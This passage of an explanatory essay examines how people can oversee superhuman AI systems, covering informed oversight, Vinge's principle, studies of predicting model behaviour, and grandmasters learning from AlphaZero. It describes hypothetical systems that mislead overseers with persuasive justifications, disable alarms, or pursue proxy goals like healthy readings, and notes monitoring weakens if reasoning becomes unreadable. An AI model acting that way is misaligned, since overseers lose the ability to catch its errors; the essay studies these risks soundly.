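This requires the most difficult form of error detection. Appreciation is not enough, because a harmful action can come with a convincing account of why it is good. Prediction is not enough either, since a person can foresee an action without knowing what it does. The overseer needs access to the facts that the system relies on, but does not need to understand everything about how it works. Christiano compares this to linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. It finds a better line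 than most people could draw by hand, but it probably relies on no fact that its user lacks.

Learning from approval makes oversight harder because training can lower *h*, which the model treats as fixed. The system described earlier made 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, of which the overseer caught 60. Suppose that developers train it on the overseer's rejections until it stops making the kinds of errors the overseer can catch. Its accuracy rises to 96%, but the overseer misses all 40 remaining errors, so *h* is now zero. If the overseer still rejects 5% of right outputs and the fallback is right half the time, their intervention loses 24 right answers per 1,000 and gains none. The overseer is as competent as before but can no longer improve the results, and they would see only that they were finding fewer errors.

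One remedy is to let the overseer inspect the system's reasoning as well as its actions. *Informed oversight* points out that this requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. Language models make this easier for now, because many of them write out their reasoning in ordinary text. UK AISI warns that future models may reason in an internal form that people cannot read, in which case "one of the strongest sources of oversight we currently have disappears". Monitoring would then have to rely more on actions, and UK AISI treats it as an open question whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

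A simpler remedy is to reject every action that the overseer does not understand. Christiano objects that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Rejecting them all would give up much of what makes a superhuman system useful, and the overseer would lose out to less careful competitors. If the overseer instead accepts them because similar actions have worked before, he faces the original problem again, since the earlier actions may only have seemed to work. Christiano also doubts that actions divide neatly into those people understand and those they don't, because almost any action has some consequences that nobody has thought of.

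His argument is strongest when the system can influence the evidence by which people judge it, as the network defender can, and weaker when it can't. A dosing system that had learned to write persuasive justifications for its orders could mislead the doctor, but it could not alter a blood sample that a separate laboratory analyses. The hospital could then discover bad doses without knowing everything the system knows, provided the results came back in time to treat the patient.

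## Can people oversee a system whose next choice they cannot predict?

The doctor could act on a laboratory result without knowing what dose the system would order next. Most overseers of superhuman systems will also have to work without knowing the system's next choice, because a short argument shows that nobody can predict such a system move by move. The argument holds within limits, but it allows more oversight than it first seems to.

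### Vinge's Principle

The idea comes from fiction. The novelist Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human being with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the same thought to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. The argument has five steps:

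1. Suppose a person can say, in every position, which move Deep Blue will make.
2. That person can sit down at a board and make the predicted move each time.
3. They then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue plays better than any person.
5. So no person can predict all its moves.

The conclusion is only that people cannot predict every move. They can predict many of a superhuman system's choices, and Go professionals often play the move an engine would pick. But someone who predicts nine moves in ten may still lose the game because of the one they missed. The argument also fails in very simple games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play it better than people can.

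A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. That is true in theory, which is why the principle applies only to people working without machines. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. Another copy of the program would predict the moves in time, but it would make the same mistakes.

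People can know a good deal about a system without being able to predict its moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they knew that it would choose moves that led to positions it scored highly, and that it would probably win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for this state, in which people become less sure of a system's next action and more sure of the final result as the system gets stronger.

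### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone can be unsure of every move and still be sure of the result, even though the moves produce the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary second player called RandomBlue.

Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down the odds that it will choose each legal move. Even an observer who knows nothing about chess can give well-calibrated odds, for example by assigning 5% to each of 20 legal moves. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's odds. In any position, the observer therefore assigns the same odds to Deep Blue's next move and RandomBlue's, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

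Suppose a fairly skilled observer gives a 50% probability to the move Deep Blue makes, 40 times in a row. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random according to the observer's probabilities, has about a one in a trillion chance of making the same 40 choices. It will soon play an inferior move, and then another. Deep Blue chooses its moves through calculations that the observer cannot do, so the probabilities describe only the observer's uncertainty about what it will play.

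The observer should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move from the two players. Suppose the observer thinks a queen move is best and gives it a 60% chance of being played, while giving a quiet king move 2%. Deep Blue always plays the move it scores highest, so if it plays the king move, that move must have outscored every alternative. The king move is therefore probably much better than the observer thought, though the queen move may also be worse. The observer should now expect to do worse in the game. If RandomBlue plays the king move, it has only drawn an unlikely move at random. The observer has no reason to think better of the move and should expect to win sooner.

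A reader's comment on *Expected Creative Surprises*, an earlier essay on the same idea by the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares this to betting against someone who may be better informed. The only sure way to avoid losing money is to decline some bets. An overseer who overrules a superhuman system because its choice looks odd is making such a bet.

### Why surprise is a poor alarm

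Some professionals mistook moves by the Go program AlphaGo for errors. In a piece on the Future of Life Institute's website, Yudkowsky argued that when AlphaGo plays an unexpected move, people should doubt their own assessment rather than the move. He likened spotting its mistakes to spotting a profitable pattern in share prices by eye. His advice is reasonable for a typical surprising move, but it goes too far as a general rule, since people later found a blind spot in superhuman Go programs.

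Kasparov's first game against Deep Blue in the 1997 match shows how the advice can mislead. Near the end, Deep Blue made a move that puzzled him. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one designer's explanation that a glitch had prevented the program from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one. Kasparov took the move for deep strategy, which would have been the right conclusion if Deep Blue had been choosing normally, but for that turn he was playing RandomBlue. He won that game, but lost two of the next five and drew the other three. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston recounts the writer Nate Silver's argument that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, though Boyd adds that we will never know exactly how it affected his play.

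Kasparov could not tell from his own surprise whether a move was a malfunction or a brilliant idea. A surprising move should worry an overseer less if the system's good moves are often surprising too. For example, suppose a system is right 99% of the time, and 60% of its wrong moves surprise the overseer.

| Share of right moves that surprise the overseer | Surprising moves per 1,000 | Chance that a surprising move is wrong |
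|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 38% |
| 5% | 56 | 11% |
| 20% | 204 | 3% |
| 50% | 501 | 1% |

In the top row, surprise is a useful sign of error. An ordinary thermostat fits this row because it nearly always does what people expect, so odd behaviour probably means a fault. Under Vinge's Principle, superhuman systems tend towards the lower rows, because much of their advantage lies in good moves that people would not have thought of. At 20%, a surprising move is three times as likely to be wrong as an average one, but it is still right 97% of the time, so rejecting every surprising move would lower accuracy unless the fallback were right more than 97% of the time.

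Surprise can still help an overseer decide which outputs to send to a slower, reliable check, if there is one.

### When it helps to know the goal

If people can predict a system's results better than its moves, they might oversee it by its results. This works well in chess. The rules define winning, the programmers built Deep Blue to win, and its users wanted it to win. A confident forecast that Deep Blue will achieve its goal is therefore good news for its users.

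Outside games, someone has to establish what the system is aiming for. Arbital suggests inferring this from past results. If a short description covers the results of the system's earlier actions, that description may be its goal, and people can expect similar results in future. But several descriptions may fit. If the hospital's dosing system has kept every patient's recorded blood sugar in the healthy range for a year, its goal might be healthy patients or healthy readings. While the sensors work, every dose serves both goals, so the year's records cannot distinguish them. If a sensor starts to read too high, a system aiming for healthy readings will harm the patient by giving too much insulin, and it will do so more reliably if it is better at reaching its goal.

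People can also recognise that a system is effective without knowing what it is for. In Arbital's example, someone who finds an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that its builders were very capable and wanted to move electricity efficiently, even with no idea what the electricity was for. Such evidence shows an overseer only that a system is competent, and Christiano's network defender would look just as competent if it were disabling the alarms.

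Limits on what a system can do are often easier to know than its goal. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Similarly, the doctor on the ward knows that no order can exceed the maximum dose, however unpredictable the orders are. Such limits become harder to identify as a system gets more ways to act. A chess program can only output legal moves, but nobody can list everything an AI agent might do with a web browser and a company's passwords.

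### Foreseeing a move and judging it

An overseer who could predict the system's moves might still miss its errors. In one chess ending, White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. An overseer counting pieces would put White about four pawns ahead. But if the pawn's final square is not the colour the bishop moves on, and Black's king reaches that corner, the game is a draw, because White can never drive the king out.

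Suppose a simple engine that mostly counts pieces can exchange into this ending from a winning position. A player who also counts pieces predicts the exchange and approves of it. A player who knows about the corner predicts it too, because they know how the engine counts, but sees that it throws away the win. Both get full marks on a test of prediction, but only the second detects the error. Anyone who has learned to predict an engine by learning to judge positions as it does risks being like the first player, because they will tend to share its mistakes.

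An overseer does not need to predict a move to see that it is bad. Even a club chess player can tell when a move they didn't expect loses the queen.

So Vinge's Principle rules out complete prediction but not oversight, since an overseer can often detect errors without predicting every choice. Prediction would be most useful for anticipating failures, where the overseer only has to foresee what kind of case will go wrong. Several experiments have tested how well people predict what AI systems will do, though mostly with systems that were not superhuman at the task.

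### Do explanations help people predict?

One way to test a model's explanation of its answer is to see whether it helps people predict what the model will do in a different case. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks a language model whether dolphins swim. It answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user will then expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though both answers are correct.

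Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early and careful version of this test. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would label a film review positive or negative, and others whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. In one form of the test, participants studied 16 examples of the network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other form, they saw an input and the network's output, and predicted its output on an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that the network was wrong as often as right, which meant participants could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

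Two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped, each only in some conditions. One, LIME, approximates the network's behaviour around a single case with a simple weighted sum and shows which features carry the most weight. It raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. The other showed people the most similar example that the network had learned, and raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points, from 63%. The margins of error were around 10 points because the 2,166 responses were spread over ten combinations of method and task, so the study could have missed smaller benefits.

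In one case, the network rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The explanation gave people no way to tell what would happen without that word. When "teary" replaced it, only 7 of 13 responses, across all the methods, correctly predicted that the rating would turn negative. Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, and found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly.

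Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested whether such explanations helped 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation, with and without its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, or roughly 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People did best when the explanation stated a rule that they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a plausible detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

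More recent models have not clearly improved on this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five AI models in place of human predictors, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations from the models being predicted did not help any of the five. Training the predicted models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the resulting explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the answer. The predictors were not people, so the result applies only partly to human overseers. But it suggests that an overseer who already predicts a system fairly well could predict it less well by trusting its explanations of itself.

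### Do people expect the right failures?

An overseer who has watched a system for a while can also use what it has got right and wrong so far as evidence. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from such evidence. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. People did not change their estimates at all for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers looked for pairs that would change them. Wrong answers tended to change people's estimates more than right ones.

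To test how well these generalisations fit real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate the participants and compared its predictions with the performance of eight models. If *b* is the predicted probability that a model will answer a question correctly, the score for that question is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, divided by the highest total possible. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, which suits a person who uses the model whenever *b* is above 50%. With α = 99, wrong answers count 99 times as much, which suits someone who uses the model only when 99% sure it will be right.

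GPT-4 scored best at the 50% standard, with 0.569, and worst at the 99% standard, with 0.379. The best score at the 99% standard was only 0.392, so the ranking matters less than how poorly people's expectations fitted all the models. In one case, people saw a model keep track of players' positions in a football match and became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

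A stronger model can therefore do worse in practice. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Users soon learn to ask the first model only arithmetic questions, which it always answers correctly. They assume the second can do all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is wrong a third of the time.

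In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for language models.

People can partly predict which questions a language model will get wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They ranked the questions by how likely people thought an average person was to fail them. Models generally did worse as this difficulty rose, but they still made mistakes at almost every level, including low ones. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, most of the improvement came on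 medium and hard questions. Newer models also refused fewer questions, and gave plausible wrong answers to many that earlier models had refused.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark the models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. People often accepted wrong answers, and they did not become more sceptical on harder questions, although they could tell which ones were hard. They judged answers reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. An anagram takes effort to solve, but anyone can check a proposed answer by comparing the letters. The participants were mostly not experts, and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

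Current models make far fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are no easier to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. The tasks came in sets of four near-copies, and the researchers also estimated how often each model would get all four right four times in a row. The best score was 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%.

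Kelly and colleagues compared 19 kinds of task and found that those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found counting objects among the easiest tasks. This need not contradict the earlier result, because Zhou and colleagues compared easy and hard questions within each task. Kelly and colleagues also wrote their prompts to make models fail, which exaggerates the mismatch.

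When a model failed one task in a set, it was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the near-copies. The 12 best models usually failed only one task in any set where they failed at all, and solved the other three on all six attempts. An overseer who saw one of these failures and avoided similar tasks would lose many right answers and prevent few wrong ones. Broader patterns were more useful for anticipating failures. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. A person could learn from such statistics to distrust a model's counts, but not to predict which count would be wrong.

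People may also adjust too little for the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new task and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept the success rate it had shown, that chance would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, though success also depended on the participants' own instructions to the tool. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could be chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't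 mind an unhumanlike pattern of errors if it is easy to learn, as it was here.

People can't yet rely on a system to predict where it will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success. Most models did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would pass from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Anthropic's Claude models.

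Experts may be better than a model at judging which of its predictions are likely to be right. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and human experts rated how difficult each question was and how feasible it was to answer. The models were right more often on questions the experts rated easier and more feasible, while the models' own ratings were less reliable indicators of their accuracy. A laboratory could use such expert ratings to choose which of a model's predictions to test first, even when no expert could say what the model would predict.

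## What did grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

People can learn from a system whose moves they cannot predict. The best-known test of this used AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind trained without any human games. AlphaZero played against itself, starting with random moves, and adjusted its neural network based on the results. For each position, the network gives a probability for each move and an expected result. AlphaZero uses the network to search through possible sequences of moves before it chooses one.

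In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its lines. The team published a revised version of the paper in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

### Human ideas inside the network

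An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people already knew, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. A neural network computes its output in a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its activations. The paper used linear probes, which estimate a concept by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. If a probe estimates a concept well in new positions, the layer holds information about that concept in an easily readable form.

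McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. They also fitted a simple formula to predict the network's evaluations from only the difference in pieces between the two sides. After 128,000 training steps, the formula gave the pieces roughly the values that beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the program first learned what the pieces were worth and only later came to understand attacks on the king.

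The probes usually became more accurate up to about the tenth of the 20 layers, then levelled off or got worse. McGrath and colleagues inferred that the later layers were either selecting moves or computing something not on their list of human concepts.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts became clearly harder to detect in the later layers of a different program, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed it for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects a knight). Accuracy fell from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, where guessing would give about 50%. When they applied probes trained on ordinary chess to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting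 squares, accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". They may be right, but layers close to the output may also stop representing a concept because earlier layers have already taken it into account. Probes show that information is present, not that the network uses it, and Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, note that other studies have questioned how reliable probes are. It is safer to conclude that lists of human concepts describe the later layers poorly. Schut and colleagues searched those layers for ideas that people might not have.

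### Finding ideas that have no name

A probe can only find a concept that researchers know how to define. Schut and colleagues started instead from AlphaZero's choices. They represented a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

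To find the weights, they compare two lines that AlphaZero considered from the same position, one that it preferred and one that it rated lower. Let *v* be the list of weights, and let *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and the lower-rated line. The method looks for the *v* with the smallest total size, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, for which

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step *t*.

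If a plan aims to avoid something, the method reverses the inequality. Keeping the total size of the weights small makes most of them zero, so the direction is sparse. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 5, 2 and 7 in the preferred line and 5, 4 and 3 in the other. The method would put its weight on the third number, which separates the two lines most, and ignore the rest. One layer in the study has 16,384 activations.

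A direction could fit one pair of lines by accident, so the method also compares the preferred line with lower-rated lines that branch off at later moves. It ignores pairs in which AlphaZero rated the two lines about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they chose positions from its games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

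Many directions found in this way represent familiar ideas, or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trains on some of these positions and is tested on others. Training on any of a stronger player's moves might help, so for comparison a second student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that trained on the concept improved much more. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

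The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through the network, extracted the main patterns in the activations, and measured how accurately they could rebuild each concept's direction from each set of patterns. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

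"Novel" therefore means only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games when AlphaZero's own network represents both. A grandmaster may already know the concept but rarely use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage.

The last step turns each concept into puzzles. A puzzle is a position in which the concept's direction separates the line AlphaZero chose from a lower-rated one, and the answer is AlphaZero's move. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece on the edge of the board with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues,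 this slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

### The test with four grandmasters

The experiment had three phases. To set a baseline, each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player had a different set of concepts.

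The preprint reports the results as percentages, and the PNAS version gives the numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. The PNAS table lists 7 out of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which is consistent with 7 out of 16. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

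The fourth player solved only one more puzzle in the second set, which is no evidence of learning. The first player's result is stronger evidence. If study had made no difference and this player's five correct answers had fallen at random among the 24 puzzles, all five would have landed in the second set about 2% of the time. All four players improved, which is also some evidence of learning. Without any learning, each would have had slightly less than an even chance of improving, so the chance of all four improving would have been less than 1 in 16.

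Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, so with those counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation gives at least 0.32. The gain would still be larger than chance would normally produce, but the range of uncertainty would be wide, from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four.

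The numbers are much too small to show which concepts the players learned. A player who learned nothing and had an even chance of solving each puzzle would still do better on the second of two four-puzzle sets 36% of the time, and worse just as often.

The lack of a control group is a larger problem. Some grandmasters could have solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, which would have shown how much people improve through practice alone. Others could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. If they had improved just as much, the grandmasters would have learned something general, such as to look longer at quiet and unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues included this second kind of control only when they taught neural networks.

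The researchers acknowledge that the study phase may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with top grandmasters, who routinely search for such moves, but say the size of the effect is unclear. The players may also have had different amounts of experience with AlphaZero. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess website Lichess, names the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already helped McGrath and colleagues analyse AlphaZero's games.

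### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in more detail than the others. A player tested on it solved none of four puzzles before studying and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the player chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move that puts White's bishop on the square e3 on move nine. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal.

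Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. White seems to have achieved nothing except to move Black's pawn one square. But that pawn stood in front of the place where Black's king will go, and the change makes a queen sacrifice possible:

1. Black castles, which brings the king behind the pawn.
2. The players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there.
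3. Black moves a knight to g4, which exposes White's queen to attack from a bishop.
4. White ignores the threat and captures the knight with a pawn.
5. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which together are worth about three pawns less. Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, and White has the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

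In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a modest queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained that the queen move kept a black knight off a strong square, protected a pawn and supported the sacrifice, but called the plan "not natural". Another comment in the study describes a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

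These comments are good evidence of appreciation because the player gave specific reasons for the move in their own words. But the player gave those reasons after failing to solve the puzzle and seeing the answer.

It is less clear what the player then learned. The Lichess post argues that strong players often know a concept, and even notice it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. Schut and colleagues agree that grandmasters already know it can be useful to provoke a weakening pawn move, but to see the full value of 9.Bg5, they have to find the queen sacrifice four moves later. On this view, the players may have lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate, not its concepts. Studying its lines could still have helped by showing them which unlikely moves deserved more calculation.

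The preprint also describes a concept that a player did not learn. The key moves in the two positions that illustrate it are 33.g4 and 18.a4, both pawn moves but on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. The player had to work out what such positions had in common from a handful of examples, with no label or explanation, and this may not have been enough. Schut and colleagues say that even for the concept behind 9.Bg5, it may not be clear exactly what the examples share. The new puzzles may also have been harder, or the player may have overthought them, and four puzzles are too few to tell these explanations apart.

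### What counted as a correct answer

The study tested reproduction, since the players had to find good moves in new positions.

However, a move was marked correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it, which is how one would score a test of predicting AlphaZero's moves. Scoring moves by their quality would give the same result when a position has one best move and AlphaZero finds it. When several moves are equally good, a player can choose one of them and get no credit. When AlphaZero is wrong, a player who sees the mistake and plays a better move gets no credit, while a player who copies the mistake gets full credit.

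Two puzzles in the preprint suggest that this was a real difficulty. In one, AlphaZero's move led to a draw, and a grandmaster considered it the wrong choice in practice. The other had many viable answers. Part of the disagreement may come from different aims. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be weaker, tired or short of time. A grandmaster may reasonably avoid a drawing line if the alternative gives a human opponent more chances to make mistakes.

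Different training runs of AlphaZero do not always produce the same move preferences. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the four networks' preferences in the Ruy Lopez, an opening where many experts consider two of Black's possible third moves equally good.

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
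| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

A player who pushed the pawn would have matched the preference of only two of these four networks. These preferences are the networks' probabilities before search, so their final choices might differ less. But the probabilities show that a strong preference for one move does not mean the other is worse.

The way Schut and colleagues selected positions could make such cases more common. They looked for concepts where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, but the versions were only 75 rating points apart. At that gap, the weaker version would still score about 40% on average against the stronger one, counting a draw as half a win. In some of these positions the stronger version will have learned something important, but in others both moves may be good.

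The filters give only limited protection against this, and every stage relies on AlphaZero's own evaluation of its moves. The concept search discards pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, which removes some arbitrary choices. But the puzzle filters did not require a minimum gap between the best move and the next best. The teachability filter doesn't help either, because it counts a student as successful when the student picks the same move as its teacher.

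*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), a study of how to explain engine moves, used a stricter rule. It compared the best move with an alternative that Stockfish 18, the strongest chess engine at the time, scored at least 0.75 pawns lower. The study's rules also imply that every other move in the position scored at least 0.25 pawns below the best one, so a player who chose differently would very probably have chosen a worse move.

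Even a strong engine is not a perfect answer key, because it can play well without playing perfectly. For this reason, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked AlphaZero-style programs move by move against exact solutions. Exact solutions are not available for chess positions with many pieces, but an examiner could accept any move that a different engine, given plenty of time, scored almost as highly as the best move.

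Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used, so others could count how many have more than one good answer. They did not publish the players' individual answers, for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the study can check how many of the 39 answers marked wrong in the first phase were good moves.

Strict marking alone would not explain why scores rose, because it applied in both phases and the random split should have spread the doubtful puzzles fairly evenly. But it does leave two possible explanations for the rise. The grandmasters may have become better at finding strong moves, or they may have become better at guessing which of several good moves AlphaZero would choose, which they could do without playing any better chess.

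### What the result does establish

Schut and colleagues present the human experiment as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. Their case that the players learned from AlphaZero is still reasonable. They tested the players on new positions, where remembering answers would not help, rather than asking whether they felt they had learned something. The players were already among the best in the world, with little left to learn from ordinary teaching, and they received no explanation in words. Yet all of them agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing only a few examples of each concept. In their summary, Schut and colleagues take this to suggest that the concepts lie "at the frontier of human understanding".

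They also suggest that grandmasters know most of the ingredients of AlphaZero's plans but have firm habits about when each one applies. AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If this is right, the players needed to see familiar ideas in positions where their training had taught them not to look for them, rather than learn an entirely new set of concepts.

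The result would be important even if the gain were smaller than it appears, because it makes it plausible that the best people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. It does not show how much they can learn. After studying, the players still failed to give AlphaZero's answer in 27 of 51 puzzles, though every puzzle came from a concept that another network had been able to learn.

### Knowing when the idea fails

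The grandmasters never had to judge a move that AlphaZero might have got wrong, and the marking treated all its moves as right. The results therefore don't show whether studying the program made the players better or worse at noticing its mistakes. They might have learned which features make a sacrifice work, which would help them recognise one that doesn't, but they might equally have learned to trust strange moves, which would make a bad one harder to catch. Strong players do sometimes overrule engines, but the evidence for that comes from outside this experiment.

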